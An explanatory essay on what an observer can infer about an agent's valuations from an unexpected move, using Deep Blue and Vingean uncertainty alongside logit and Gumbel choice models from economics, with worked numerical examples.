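# What an unexpected move tells an observer about how the agent values its options

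## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

When a capable agent makes a move an observer did not expect, the move is evidence of how the agent rates its options. If the agent picks the option it rates highest, it rates the unexpected move above the one the observer had in mind. Writers on artificial intelligence developed this inference using chess, where the goal is clear and programs have long played better than most of the people who watch them.

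In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in a match. Suppose an amateur plays Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, writes down a probability for every move it could make. In one position she gives 60 per cent to a rook move, 30 per cent to a pawn move, 10 per cent to a bishop sacrifice and almost nothing to the rest. Deep Blue sacrifices the bishop. She must then decide what to think of the sacrifice, the rook move she thought most likely, and her chances in the rest of the game.

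Deep Blue is the *agent*, the person or program that chooses the move. The amateur is the *observer*, who predicted the move, sees it, and revises her beliefs about the agent. In a simplified picture, a chess program looks ahead from each available move and estimates its chance of winning after that move. This is the agent's *value estimate* of the move, measured by the agent's own goals. The move's *true value* is how well it would in fact serve those goals, which may differ from the estimate. An agent that chooses the option with the highest value estimate is an *optimiser*, even if bad estimates lead it to choose badly. Its value estimate of the option it chose is the *achieved estimate*.

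The observer's *surprise* at a move is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave it beforehand. The rook move would have surprised her by −ln 0.6, about 0.51, while the sacrifice surprises her by −ln 0.1, about 2.30. Her *revision* is the change in her expectation of a value estimate after she sees the choice. The inference is a claim about how revision depends on surprise.

Surprise means little if the observer assigns probabilities carelessly, so the argument assumes she is *calibrated*, meaning that events she gives probability *p* happen in a fraction *p* of cases. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. The simplest method, described in *Vingean uncertainty* on Arbital (an online reference work for which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote), is to give each of 20 legal moves a probability of 5 per cent. Exactly one of the twenty happens, so the observer is sure to be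 calibrated. But every move then surprises her by the same amount, about 3.00, so no move stands out as unexpected. The inference therefore also requires that she can tell likely moves from unlikely ones.

### Why the observer cannot foresee every move

As long as Deep Blue plays better than the amateur, some of its moves will surprise her. The argument for this began as a remark about fiction. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected the story, saying "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge described this in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* and concluded that anyone who tries to imagine intelligences greater than our own reaches a point where extrapolation breaks down. Arbital's *Vinge's Law* quotes him at length and adds Yudkowsky's short version, that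 characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. An author who knew how such a character would think would have to be that smart too.

Outside fiction, the rule becomes Vinge's principle. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in any domain too complicated for perfect play. If an amateur chess player could always predict Deep Blue's moves, she could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves in her own games. She does not play that well, so she cannot always predict them.

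Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presented the argument as a formal proof by contradiction about superintelligence, a system smarter than any person. Someone who could accurately predict the system's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. The proof rules out only precise and consistent prediction. Yampolskiy allows that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance. In chess, even a beginner can predict Deep Blue's move when it is in check and has one legal reply.

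The principle also doesn't apply when the weaker party already plays perfectly. An adult who knows basic tic-tac-toe strategy can draw against any opponent, however clever, because that strategy leaves nothing to exploit.

A reader's comment below Arbital's article raises a sharper objection. Deep Blue is a program, so a person could in principle carry out all its computations on paper and find its exact move. Arbital's wording allows for this, since it refers to prediction "without machine aid", and the reader grants that the work would take an unfeasible amount of time. But anyone who did this could also play as well as Deep Blue, given the same enormous time for each move, as the proof requires. The objection bears on whether Deep Blue is more intelligent than the person with the paper or only faster. It doesn't weaken the link between predicting and playing, and it doesn't help an amateur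 who has to write down her probabilities during a game.

Yudkowsky (2015) warns in *Cognitive uncontainability* that an agent's unpredictability does not imply that it is capable. A program may behave in ways nobody foresaw because it searches a part of the space of strategies that people find hard to handle, yet still be less competent than they are. The observer therefore needs other grounds for believing that the agent is capable, such as its record of results.

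### Foreseeing the result without the moves

Vinge concluded that beyond a certain point we would no longer be able to understand the world. Yudkowsky agreed that we cannot predict a smarter agent's exact moves, but not that this leaves us helpless. His *Belief in Intelligence*, an October 2008 essay on the site Read the Sequences, begins by asking what it means to call Kasparov a better chess player than a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. If he had to predict either man's next move in a given position, he would look for the best move he could find and give the same answer for both. So if the belief that Kasparov is better means anything, it must mean something other than a different prediction of his next move.

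Believing that Kasparov is a stronger player than Mr. G means forecasting how their game will end, with more probability on the final positions in which Kasparov wins. A draw or a loss for him therefore counts against the belief. Wins, draws and losses each include a vast number of final positions, and the forecaster need not have any particular one in mind.

The essay's other example involves no opponent. A local friend drives a visitor to the airport in a city the visitor does not know. At each junction the visitor cannot predict whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight, but he is confident from the start that it will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town and took a completely different route.

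Yudkowsky contrasts the visitor's forecast with two ordinary ways of predicting something. One is to run a model forward step by step from the present state, as an astronomer does to forecast the positions of the planets precisely. The other, which is sometimes possible, is to use a formula that skips the steps. For example, a coin that shows heads and turns over every minute will show heads again after a hundred minutes, because a hundred is even. That formula also gives the coin's state at any minute along the way, such as minute 37, whereas the visitor can predict the destination but not the turns at the junctions before it.

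The visitor's forecast depends on his beliefs that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city. He doesn't need to know a single street himself, but he does need to be right about the friend's goal. If the friend has in fact planned a surprise party across town, the forecast will be wrong however well the friend drives.

Arbital calls the observer's position Vingean uncertainty. As she comes to think an agent is more capable, she becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of their outcome. An unexpected turn by the friend should therefore barely reduce the visitor's confidence. He will more likely suppose that there is a short cut, or that there are roadworks on the street he had expected to take.

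### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

That last thought holds only if the turn was chosen for a reason. Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment to separate chosen surprises from accidental ones in "Expected Creative Surprises", published on 24 October 2008, the day before the essay on Kasparov and the airport. He imagined a computer that picks its moves at random, with exactly the probabilities he would give to Kasparov's moves in the same position. The unpredictability of intelligence is "not like the noisy unpredictability of a random number generator", in a line that Yampolskiy uses as an epigraph.

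The later Arbital article recasts the experiment with Deep Blue. Its imaginary player, RandomBlue, picks each move at random, using the observer's probabilities for Deep Blue's next move. Any such process is a *randomised copy* of the agent. In the amateur's position, RandomBlue would move the rook six times in ten, push the pawn three times in ten and sacrifice the bishop once in ten. Her forecast is the same for both players, so the sacrifice would surprise her by 2.30 from either one, and her expected surprise before the move is about 0.90 for both. Yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to have a much better chance against RandomBlue.

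Yampolskiy offers the heuristic that the amount of surprise is proportionate to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. RandomBlue is a counterexample if surprise means the improbability of the move, since it surprises the amateur as much as she expects Deep Blue to and is a much weaker player. (The measure he has in mind is the so-called Bayesian surprise, the difference between the observer's beliefs before and after the event, which is closer to what is here called revision.)

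There is something odd about the amateur's state of mind. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each taken given the moves before it:

P(m₁, m₂, …, mₙ) = P(m₁) × P(m₂ | m₁) × … × P(mₙ | m₁, …, mₙ₋₁)

Suppose an observer gives Deep Blue and RandomBlue the same move probabilities in every position, and would answer their moves in the same way. The probability of any complete game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, so it is the same against either player. Her chance of winning is the sum of the probabilities of the games she wins, so her forecasts commit her to equal chances against the two players, which she does not believe she has.

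Arbital's explanation is that the observer lacks logical omniscience, the ability to see everything that follows from what she believes. She cannot multiply out her move probabilities over all possible games, so she forecasts the result from what she knows about how each player selects its moves. If she could do the multiplication, she would discover that her probabilities for Deep Blue's moves describe a much worse player, and she would have to change them. For any real observer of a strong chess program, the forecast implied by her move probabilities differs from the one she actually makes, and her beliefs about the agent include more than her probabilities for its next move.

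From this Arbital draws two conclusions:

- When Deep Blue makes a move to which the observer gave a low probability, she should expect the rest of the game to go better for Deep Blue, and worse for her, than she expected before.
- When RandomBlue makes such a move, she should expect to beat it sooner than she expected before.

The reasoning behind the first is as follows. EU[*y*], or expected utility, is Deep Blue's value estimate of a move *y*, which in chess is the estimated probability of winning. If Deep Blue plays the sacrifice, *z*, then, exact ties aside, EU[*z*] was greater than EU[*y*] for every other move *y*, including the rook move, *x*. Deep Blue may have rated *x* lower than the observer had supposed. But *z* also had to beat the pawn move and all the others, so Arbital argues that the observer should mostly conclude that Deep Blue rated *z* unexpectedly high.

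The observer would have to calculate how much higher Deep Blue rates the sacrifice than she supposed. She also can't infer from this alone that it rates its whole position higher. Deep Blue could rate the sacrifice slightly higher than she supposed and still rate its position lower than she did, if the rook move was a blunder and the sacrifice was the best of several poor options.

When RandomBlue makes an unexpected move, its random number generator happened to pick a move that the observer had good reason to think was poor.

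### Instrumental efficiency

Because Deep Blue is an optimiser, the observer can infer that it rated the sacrifice above the rook move, but not that the sacrifice was the better move. To infer that, the observer also needs to trust Deep Blue's estimates, and here Arbital's argument appeals to a property it calls instrumental efficiency. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines this property relative to an observer and within a domain. An agent is instrumentally efficient if its strategy always does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy the observer can think of. Such an agent may play imperfectly, as long as it never makes a mistake that this observer could have corrected.

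Arbital illustrates the property with a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone claims that it would use strategy X, but an observer can think of a strategy Y that she expects to yield more paperclips. If the AI is efficient relative to her, she should predict that it will not use X. If it still uses X, either Y has a flaw she missed or X yields more paperclips than she thought.

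The same holds for the amateur. Suppose she thought the rook move would give Deep Blue a 70 per cent chance of winning and the sacrifice 55 per cent. Deep Blue sacrifices, and she regards Deep Blue as efficient relative to herself. She must then believe that the sacrifice is at least as good as the rook move. She can close the 15-point gap by raising her estimate for the sacrifice, lowering her estimate for the rook move, or both, and the definition does not determine how much each should change.

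Few agents meet this standard. Arbital mentions perfect players of tic-tac-toe, and holds that no efficient agents are known outside very limited domains. Even the chess programs of its day did not qualify relative to the strongest human players, because a grandmaster with hours to think might have found a better move. Arbital compares this with the stock market, where an experienced investor dismisses out of hand anyone who claims a reliable way to predict 10 per cent price changes a month ahead. An ordinary player had reason to defer to a chess program almost that much, since it would make no mistake she could recognise. An amateur can therefore infer from a program's sacrifice that she has missed something, while a grandmaster may still suspect that the same sacrifice is an error.

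## How much should an unexpected choice raise the observer's estimate of that option?

Arbital's argument gives the direction of the revision but not its size. To calculate the size, the observer needs a probability for each move, an estimate of how the agent rates each move, and a sense of how wrong that estimate might be.

Suppose the observer is certain that Deep Blue rates a rook move at 3 points. Chess programs usually score positions in points worth about a pawn each, and these scores, unlike chances of winning, can go above 1. She thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that Deep Blue rates a sacrifice at 0, and a 10 per cent chance that it has found a hidden attack and rates the sacrifice at 5, so her expected rating for the sacrifice is 0.5. If Deep Blue sacrifices, it must have rated the sacrifice at 5, because at 0 it would have moved the rook. She therefore raises her estimate by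 4.5 points.

Real observers are unsure about every move, but the reasoning is the same. An optimising agent plays a move z only when Q(z), its value estimate for z, is higher than its estimate for every other move. If the observer's errors are independent, meaning that an error about one move is no evidence about the others, then the higher Q(z) is, the more likely z is to beat the rest. When she sees the agent play z, she applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the probability of each possible value of Q(z) by the chance that a move with that value would have won, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. This shifts probability towards higher values, so her expectation for z can only rise, or stay the same if she was already certain. Her expectation for a rejected move x can only fall, because the higher Q(x) is, the less likely z was to beat it.

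A general formula covers both cases:

revision of Q(x) after the agent plays z = Cov(Q(x), agent plays z) / P(agent plays z)

The covariance is positive if Q(x) tends to be higher when the agent plays z, and negative if it tends to be lower. So far, this concerns only the agent's estimate of a move, not its true value.

### When the errors are not independent

Suppose an investor has to buy either one lot (*a*) or two lots (*b*) of the same share, and let his value estimate Q be the profit he expects. Then Q(b) = 2Q(a). If he expected the share to rise, he would buy two lots. If he buys one, he must expect to lose money, so an observer who sees him choose *a* can infer that Q(a) is negative.

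An unexpected choice can lower the observer's estimate of the chosen option. Suppose a buyer must choose between a single lot and a double lot. The observer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that he expects a profit of 1 per lot and a 10 per cent chance that he expects a loss of 1 per lot, so she estimates that he values the single lot at 0.8 and the double lot at 1.6. He buys the single lot, which surprises her by 2.30 nats because he would do so only if he expected a loss. Her estimates fall to −1 for the single lot and −2 for the double lot. The single lot now ranks higher, as it must if he is an optimiser, but only because her estimate for the double lot fell further.

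With two options and jointly normal (bell-shaped) errors, the general formula implies that the observer should raise her estimate of the chosen option *a* exactly when the correlation between Q(a) and Q(b) is smaller than σₐ/σ_b, the ratio of her uncertainty about *a* to her uncertainty about *b*. This condition can fail when both options are bets on the same thing and the agent chooses the smaller bet, as in the share example, where the correlation is 1 and the ratio is one half. If she is equally unsure of both options, the ratio is 1, and she should raise her estimate whenever the correlation is below 1.

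A more common kind of dependence in chess doesn't invalidate the calculation. The observer may misjudge the whole position, so that Deep Blue rates every move 2 points higher than she thinks. This shared error doesn't change which move is rated highest, so she learns nothing about it from the choice. She can ignore it and apply the calculation to the remaining independent errors.

### The exact case

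Independence settles the direction of the revision. Its size depends on the probability distribution of her errors, and for one distribution the answer is very simple. This is the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model maxima, such as the highest level a river reaches in a year. In its centred form, with an average of zero, the probability that an error is at most t is

P(ε ≤ t) = exp(−exp(−t/β − γ))

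Here γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577, and β is the scale, which sets the spread of the errors. Their standard deviation is about 1.28β. The distribution is lopsided. With β = 1, the probability of an error above +3 is nearly 3 per cent, while the probability of one below −3 is about 1 in 80,000. An observer who makes such errors finds most moves slightly worse than she thought, a few far better, and hardly any far worse.

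Let vₖ be her expectation for move k, so that Q(k) = vₖ + εₖ, with independent Gumbel errors of the same scale. Her probability for each move then follows what economists call the logit rule:

pₖ = exp(vₖ/β) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/β)

The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives a short proof for β = 1. The proof uses uncentred errors, but this makes no difference because adding the same constant to every estimate cannot change the choice.

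1. Hold the error for move k at some value t. A rival j loses to k if its own error is below vₖ − vⱼ + t, which has probability exp(−exp(−(vₖ − vⱼ + t))).
2. Multiply these probabilities over all the rivals, and then by the density of t itself, exp(−t) exp(−exp(−t)). The exponents add up, and the product is exp(−t) exp(−exp(−t)/pₖ), with pₖ as in the logit rule.
3. Add up (integrate) this product over every possible t. The result is pₖ.

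The revision comes out of the same proof. Divide the product in step 2 by pₖ, and the result is the distribution of the error for k once the observer has seen the agent choose k. It is the Gumbel distribution again, with exactly the same shape, moved up by −ln pₖ. For a general scale the shift is β times as large:

revision for the chosen move = −β ln pₖ = β × surprise

*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025), a paper on inferring an agent's goals from records of its behaviour, proves the result differently. The highest of several independent Gumbel estimates with the same scale is also a Gumbel variable, so the proof combines all the other options into one strong alternative and solves the problem for two options.

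### Three moves worked through

Suppose the observer expects Deep Blue to rate three moves, A, B and C, at 3, 2 and 0 points, with centred Gumbel errors and β = 1. Dividing the exponentials of these ratings (20.09, 7.39 and 1) by their sum, 28.47, gives probabilities of 0.705 for A, 0.260 for B and 0.035 for C. If Deep Blue plays A, the observer's expectation for A rises by −ln 0.705, or 0.35. The rise is 1.35 for B if it plays B, and 3.35 for C if it plays C.

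| Deep Blue plays | Probability | Surprise | Expectation for A | Expectation for B | Expectation for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (not yet moved) | – | – | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A | 0.705 | 0.35 | 3.35 | 1.53 | −0.12 |
| B | 0.260 | 1.35 | 2.16 | 3.35 | −0.12 |
| C | 0.035 | 3.35 | 2.16 | 1.53 | 3.35 |

The estimate for the chosen move ends at 3.35 in every row, because vₖ − ln pₖ equals ln 28.47 whichever move k is. Before the move, she should also have expected the estimate for whichever move was chosen to be 3.35. An appendix to *A simple city equilibrium model with an application to teleworking* (2022) derives this expected value as the average of the highest of several such estimates.

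The falls for the rejected moves follow from a bookkeeping rule. Before the move, the observer's expectation for A has to equal the average of the expectations she might hold afterwards, weighted by their probabilities. With probability p the agent plays A, and her expectation becomes v − ln p. With probability 1 − p it plays something else, and her expectation changes by an unknown amount d. So

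v = p(v − ln p) + (1 − p)(v + d)

and therefore

d = p ln p / (1 − p)

For A this is 0.7054 × (−0.3490) / 0.2946, or −0.84. Here d is an average over the cases where Deep Blue plays B and those where it plays C, but the fall is the same in both. With Gumbel errors, the value of the better of B and C is independent of which of them it is. Once the observer knows that some move beat A, learning which move did so gives her no further information about A. For a general scale β, the change is βd.

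The observer can now quantify Arbital's claim that a very unexpected move mostly reveals a high rating for that move. Before the move, she estimated that Deep Blue rated C 3 points below A. After Deep Blue plays C, she estimates that it rates C about 1.2 points above A. The rise in her estimate of C accounts for four fifths of this 4.2-point shift, and the fall in her estimate of A accounts for the rest. Her estimate of the favourite can never fall by more than β, however strongly she expected that move, but her estimate of the chosen move can rise without limit.

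### The same problem in economics

Like the observer, economists see which option a person chooses but not how the person values it. In his survey *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden (1976) traced their approach to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that people draw their valuations at random, with normally distributed errors, and choose the option with the highest valuation. In 1959, R. Duncan Luce derived a logit rule from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same when other options become available. McFadden connected the two by showing that if the errors are independent and identically distributed, the choice probabilities follow Luce's rule only when the errors have a Gumbel distribution, which he called Weibull. He circulated his own work on the subject, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, as a working paper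 in 1972.

Thurstone assumed that the randomness in choices comes from within the person. McFadden pointed out that the mathematics is the same if each person has fixed valuations and the researcher draws people at random from a varied population. The same formulas apply to the chess observer, who is watching a single agent with definite estimates and is uncertain only about what those estimates are.

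The revision became important when economists studied what people do after they choose. A family that buys an electric heater although electricity is expensive probably has some reason the researcher cannot see, and the same reason may affect how much they run it. McFadden and Dubin (1984), in *An Econometric Analysis of Residential Electric Appliance Holdings and Consumption*, warned that a study that treats buying and using an appliance as unrelated will misjudge how electricity demand responds to prices and incomes. Bourguignon, Gurgand and Fournier (2007), in *Selection bias corrections based on the multinomial logit model*, compared several corrections for this problem on simulated data. The approach McFadden and Dubin started often did better than the most commonly used one. Corrections built on the logit rule also worked fairly well when Luce's axiom was false. This gives some reason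 to think that moderate departures from the ideal assumptions don't ruin the inference, although the test concerned relationships estimated from large samples rather than a conclusion from one choice.

Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, applied the inference to sequences of choices. They studied married couples' decisions about contraception, including sterilisation, which was irreversible. The value of staying fertile this year depends on all the couple's later choices, and working backwards from the end of life through every possible family history takes an enormous amount of computation. Hotz and Miller proved that a researcher who knows the distribution of the errors can instead recover the differences in value from the choice probabilities, estimated from how often couples in similar situations choose each option. Because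 a couple that optimises tends to choose an option when its unobserved part is high, the researcher also has to add the expected error of the chosen option.

*A Simulation Estimator for Dynamic Models of Discrete Choice* (1994) describes this addition as a correction for the selection caused by optimising behaviour. Hotz, Miller and colleagues tested their method on a simulated manager who decides each month whether to replace a bus engine. With standard Gumbel errors, the correction is γ − ln p. Centring the errors removes γ, so the correction equals the surprise, −ln p.

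### What β measures

β measures how poorly the observer knows the agent's estimates. Two observers who both gave a move a probability of 3.5 per cent are equally surprised by it. But if one has β = 1 and the other β = 0.1, the first should revise by 3.35 points and the second by only 0.335. The second observer knew the estimates well and gave the move a low probability because she expected it to lose narrowly.

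A revision can be large even when β is small. If the expectations for A, B and C stay at 3, 2 and 0 and β is halved to 0.5, the probability of C drops from 3.5 to 0.2 per cent, but she should still raise her expectation for C by 3.06 if Deep Blue plays it. C had to overtake a move she had put 3 points ahead of it, and with Gumbel errors the revision is always at least as large as that gap. However, the revision she should expect to make shrinks with β. Weighted by the probabilities of the three moves, the average rise for the chosen move is 1.91 when β = 2, 0.71 when β = 1 and 0.19 when β = 0.5.

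The observer's move probabilities alone don't determine β. Expectations of 6, 4 and 0 with β = 2 give the same probabilities as expectations of 3, 2 and 0 with β = 1, yet the revision for C is 6.70 in the first case and 3.35 in the second. The amateur who gave Deep Blue's bishop sacrifice a probability of 10 per cent has a surprise of 2.30, but to convert that into pawns she needs to estimate how far off her judgements of single moves tend to be. If the standard deviation of her errors is about one pawn, β is 0.78 and she should raise her estimate of the sacrifice by about 1.8 pawns.

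### Similar moves and other kinds of error

The exact formula depends on the Gumbel distribution as well as on independence. *Some Remarks on CCP-based Estimators of Dynamic Models* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2021) shows that the simple relationship between choice probabilities and the expected error of the chosen option does not hold in general, and gives a counterexample with normal errors.

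The formula gives too large a revision when two options are nearly identical. In an example that McFadden called a classic, people choose between a pony and a bicycle, and half choose each. The seller then adds a second bicycle that differs only in colour and trim. Half the people should still choose the pony, with a quarter choosing each bicycle, but the logit rule predicts a third for each option. Suppose an observer sensibly gives the red bicycle a probability of one quarter and someone picks it. Her surprise is 1.39, so the formula tells her to revise by 1.39β. But the choice of colour tells her almost nothing about how much that person values bicycles. She mainly learns that the person preferred a bicycle to the pony, which she had thought an even chance, so she should revise by 0.69β. A chess observer who sees two almost identical versions of the same sacrifice should therefore add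 their probabilities before calculating her surprise.

Even when the errors are independent, the shape of their distribution affects how much the observer should raise the estimate. Suppose Deep Blue has only two moves and plays the one to which the observer gave a probability of 3.5 per cent. The table compares three error distributions, each with the standard deviation of a Gumbel distribution with β = 1.

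| Distribution of the observer's errors | Rise for the move played | Fall for the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel (occasional large underestimates) | 3.35 | 0.98 |
| Normal (symmetric) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Mirrored Gumbel (occasional large overestimates) | 0.98 | 3.35 |

Mirroring the Gumbel distribution swaps the two explanations, so the observer now supposes that the favourite had a serious flaw and that the move played was only a little better than she had thought. *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (2024) derives the mirrored case for any number of options, with a long sum over groups of rejected options replacing the single logarithm. For A, B and C, the mirrored distribution lowers the probability of C from 3.5 to 1.0 per cent. If Deep Blue then plays C, her expectation rises by 1.42 for C and falls by 2.62 for A.

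So Arbital's "mostly" depends on how many serious rivals the chosen move had, as well as on optimisation. With normal errors of equal size, the observer's estimate of the chosen move rises by as much as the estimates of all the rejected moves fall in total. In the situation Arbital describes, there were several serious rivals, so the estimate of each falls a little and the estimate of the chosen move rises by much more than any one of them falls. But if there was a single strong favourite, its estimate falls by nearly as much as the chosen move's rises.

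The shape of a chess player's error distribution depends on what she tends to overlook. If she misses hidden attacks, the Gumbel distribution describes her errors better, and an unexpected sacrifice should mainly raise her estimate of how highly Deep Blue rates the sacrifice. If she more often misses the opponent's best reply, the mirrored Gumbel distribution fits better, and the sacrifice should mainly make her suspect that Deep Blue found a flaw in the move she had expected.

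## Does an unexpected move mean that the agent is doing better than expected?

Arbital gives two possible explanations for a chess program's move that an amateur didn't expect. Either the program is going to do very well, or the move she expected was much worse than it looked. Suppose she expected Deep Blue to move its rook, and it sacrificed a bishop instead. If it did so because it had found a hidden attack, she is in more trouble than she thought. If it did so because the rook move would have lost a piece, Deep Blue had fewer good options than she thought, and her chances have improved. Yet Arbital's article on Vingean uncertainty draws the stronger conclusion that after any move she thought unlikely, she should expect Deep Blue to do better than she previously expected.

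That claim is about the achieved estimate, Deep Blue's value estimate of the move it plays. Before Deep Blue moves, the observer expects some value for this estimate, although she doesn't yet know which move it will play. If the stronger claim is right, seeing an unlikely move should raise her expectation.

It can't rise after every move, because the bookkeeping rule from the previous section also applies to the achieved estimate:

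expected achieved estimate = Σₖ pₖ × (expected achieved estimate if the agent plays k)

Suppose the amateur gives Deep Blue an 80 per cent chance of winning and would raise this to 89 per cent if it sacrificed the bishop, which she thinks it will do one time in ten. Then the rook move and the pawn move must on average lower her figure to 79 per cent, so that the small, likely fall offsets the large, unlikely rise. But the rule equally allows the sacrifice to lower her figure sharply and the other moves to raise it slightly, so it can't settle whether Arbital is right.

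### When the choice carries no news

With Gumbel errors, surprise has no effect on the achieved estimate. In the earlier example with moves A, B and C, the observer expected 3.35 both before and after the move, whichever one Deep Blue played. She learned nothing about how well Deep Blue was doing, even from C, which had a 3.5 per cent chance of being played.

Deep Blue picks the best of three moves whose values the observer is uncertain about, so its choice is worth more on average than the favourite, the move that looks best to her. If she forgets this and rates the favourite, A, at 3, she may expect Deep Blue to achieve only 3. When it plays C and her estimate for C rises to 3.35, it then seems to have beaten her forecast, but it would also have seemed to do so by playing A.

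In *Invariance of the distribution of the maximum*, Fosgerau, Lindberg and colleagues (2015) studied when a choice gives no information about whether the agent is doing better than expected. They imagined well-informed people who each eat at the restaurant they like best. The invariance property holds if satisfaction has the same distribution among the diners at every restaurant, so knowing where someone eats doesn't help predict how much they enjoy it. Suppose one restaurant then improves its food. It attracts the people who were least happy elsewhere, which raises the average satisfaction of those who stay at the other restaurants. If the property still holds, satisfaction again has the same distribution at every restaurant, with a higher average than before. In the chess example, raising the observer's expectation for C from 0 to 2 would raise the expected achieved estimate from 3.35 to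 3.55, whether the agent plays A, B or C.

Fosgerau and colleagues show that the property is equivalent to statistical independence between which option is best and how good the best option is. So with Gumbel errors, evidence about how well Deep Blue is doing wouldn't help the observer predict its move either. For example, if she learned that no move could be worth more than some ceiling, her probabilities for the moves would stay the same. *A\* Sampling* (2014), a paper on using Gumbel variables to draw random samples by computer, includes this case.

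### Two moves with normal errors

The answer is different when the errors are normal. Suppose Deep Blue has two moves, which the observer expects it to rate at 2 and 0, with independent normal errors that each have a standard deviation of 1. She gives the weaker-looking move a 7.9 per cent probability of being played. If Deep Blue plays it, the rating she expects for that move rises from 0 to 1.32, and the rating she expects for the favourite falls from 2 to 0.68. Before the move, she expected Deep Blue to rate its chosen move at 2.05 on average. She now expects a rating of 1.32, so the unexpected move means that Deep Blue is doing worse than she expected.

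With errors like these, the sum of the two value estimates is independent of their difference. The choice depends only on the difference, so after either move she still expects the estimates to add up to 2. The achieved estimate is half of the sum plus half of the margin between the two estimates. When an agent chooses an unlikely move, its estimate is usually only slightly higher than the other. Here the margin averages 0.64, so the achieved estimate averages (2 + 0.64)/2, or 1.32. When the agent chooses the likelier move, the margin averages 2.23 and the achieved estimate averages 2.11.

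The result changes if the observer is certain about the favourite. Suppose she knows that Deep Blue rates it at exactly 2 and is unsure only about the other move. The probability of the other move is then 2.3 per cent. If Deep Blue plays it, she can't explain the choice by a flaw in the favourite, so Deep Blue must rate the other move above 2. Her expectation of Deep Blue's rating for the move it plays rises from 2.01 to 2.37. Arbital's stronger claim is safest in this case. With the standard deviation of her error about the other move still at 1, the unlikely move continues to raise her expectation as long as the standard deviation for the favourite stays below about 0.45.

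Suppose instead that she is certain about the unlikely move, because it forces a draw by repetition, which she knows Deep Blue rates at 0. Her estimate for the favourite is 2, with a standard deviation of 1. The draw has the same probability as before, 2.3 per cent, and she again expects an achieved estimate of 2.01. But if Deep Blue takes the draw, the achieved estimate is 0, and Deep Blue must have rated every other move lower. Two observers can therefore give an unexpected move the same probability and start with the same expectations for Deep Blue, yet be right to revise those expectations in opposite directions.

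The buyer who surprised the observer by taking one lot of shares instead of two is another example. Her expected achieved estimate fell from 1.7 (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1) to −1. People often make small or defensive choices because their other options have become worse, so an observer who took every such surprise as a sign of success would be badly wrong.

### Hidden wins and hidden losses

Most chess moves are worth roughly what they seem to be worth, but occasionally one contains a tactic that wins at once, so an estimate of its value can be far too low. Suppose two moves appear to be worth 2 and 0, but each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being a win worth 10. If both are wins, Deep Blue plays the favourite, which is the move that appears to be worth 2. So it plays the other move only if that move wins and the favourite doesn't, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.99 per cent.

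Before the move, the chance that at least one move wins is 1.99 per cent, so the expected achieved estimate is 0.0199 × 10 + 0.9801 × 2, or 2.16. If Deep Blue plays the unlikely move, the expectation rises to 10. If it plays the favourite, the expectation falls to 2.08, because the observer has learned that the other move is probably not a win. An observer who makes errors of this kind should draw the conclusion that Arbital recommends.

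Suppose instead that each move has a 1 per cent chance of being a blunder worth −10, rather than a hidden win. Deep Blue plays the unlikely move only if the favourite is a blunder and the unlikely move isn't, which again has a probability of 0.99 per cent. But this time, when the observer sees the unlikely move, the expected achieved estimate falls from 1.98 to 0. Deep Blue is doing worse than the observer expected, even though it has avoided a blunder.

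A realistic observer would allow for both kinds of oversight. If she gives each move a 1 per cent chance of being a hidden win and a 1 per cent chance of being a hidden blunder, the unlikely move has a probability of 1.97 per cent, split almost equally between the two explanations. Yet seeing that move raises her expected achieved estimate from 2.14 to 5.03. If the favourite turns out to be a blunder, Deep Blue can switch to the other move and lose only 2 points, whereas it gains 8 points if the other move turns out to win. The observer would have to think blunders about four times as common as hidden wins before the unlikely move stopped raising her estimate.

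This supports Arbital's claim more than the normal example does, but that support depends on the sizes chosen for the gain and the loss. If a hidden tactic wins only a pawn or two, the gain no longer outweighs the loss.

The table lists the cases in which two moves appear to be worth 2 and 0. It also includes the mirrored Gumbel distribution, which produces occasional large overestimates, and the Fréchet distribution, which statisticians use for maxima that can be extremely large. The Fréchet errors here have an average of zero, an exponent of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.92, close to that of the normal errors.

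| What the observer is unsure about | Probability of the unlikely move | Expected achieved estimate before the move | After the unlikely move | After the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both moves, Gumbel errors (β = 1) | 11.9% | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Both moves, normal errors | 7.9% | 2.05 | 1.32 | 2.11 |
| Both moves, mirrored Gumbel errors (β = 1) | 11.9% | 2.13 | 0.94 | 2.29 |
| Both moves, Fréchet errors | 3.1% | 2.05 | 3.30 | 2.01 |
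| Only the unlikely move, normal errors | 2.3% | 2.01 | 2.37 | 2.00 |
| Only the favourite, normal errors | 2.3% | 2.01 | 0 | 2.06 |
| Both moves, 1% hidden wins | 1.0% | 2.16 | 10 | 2.08 |
| Both moves, 1% hidden blunders | 1.0% | 1.98 | 0 | 2.00 |

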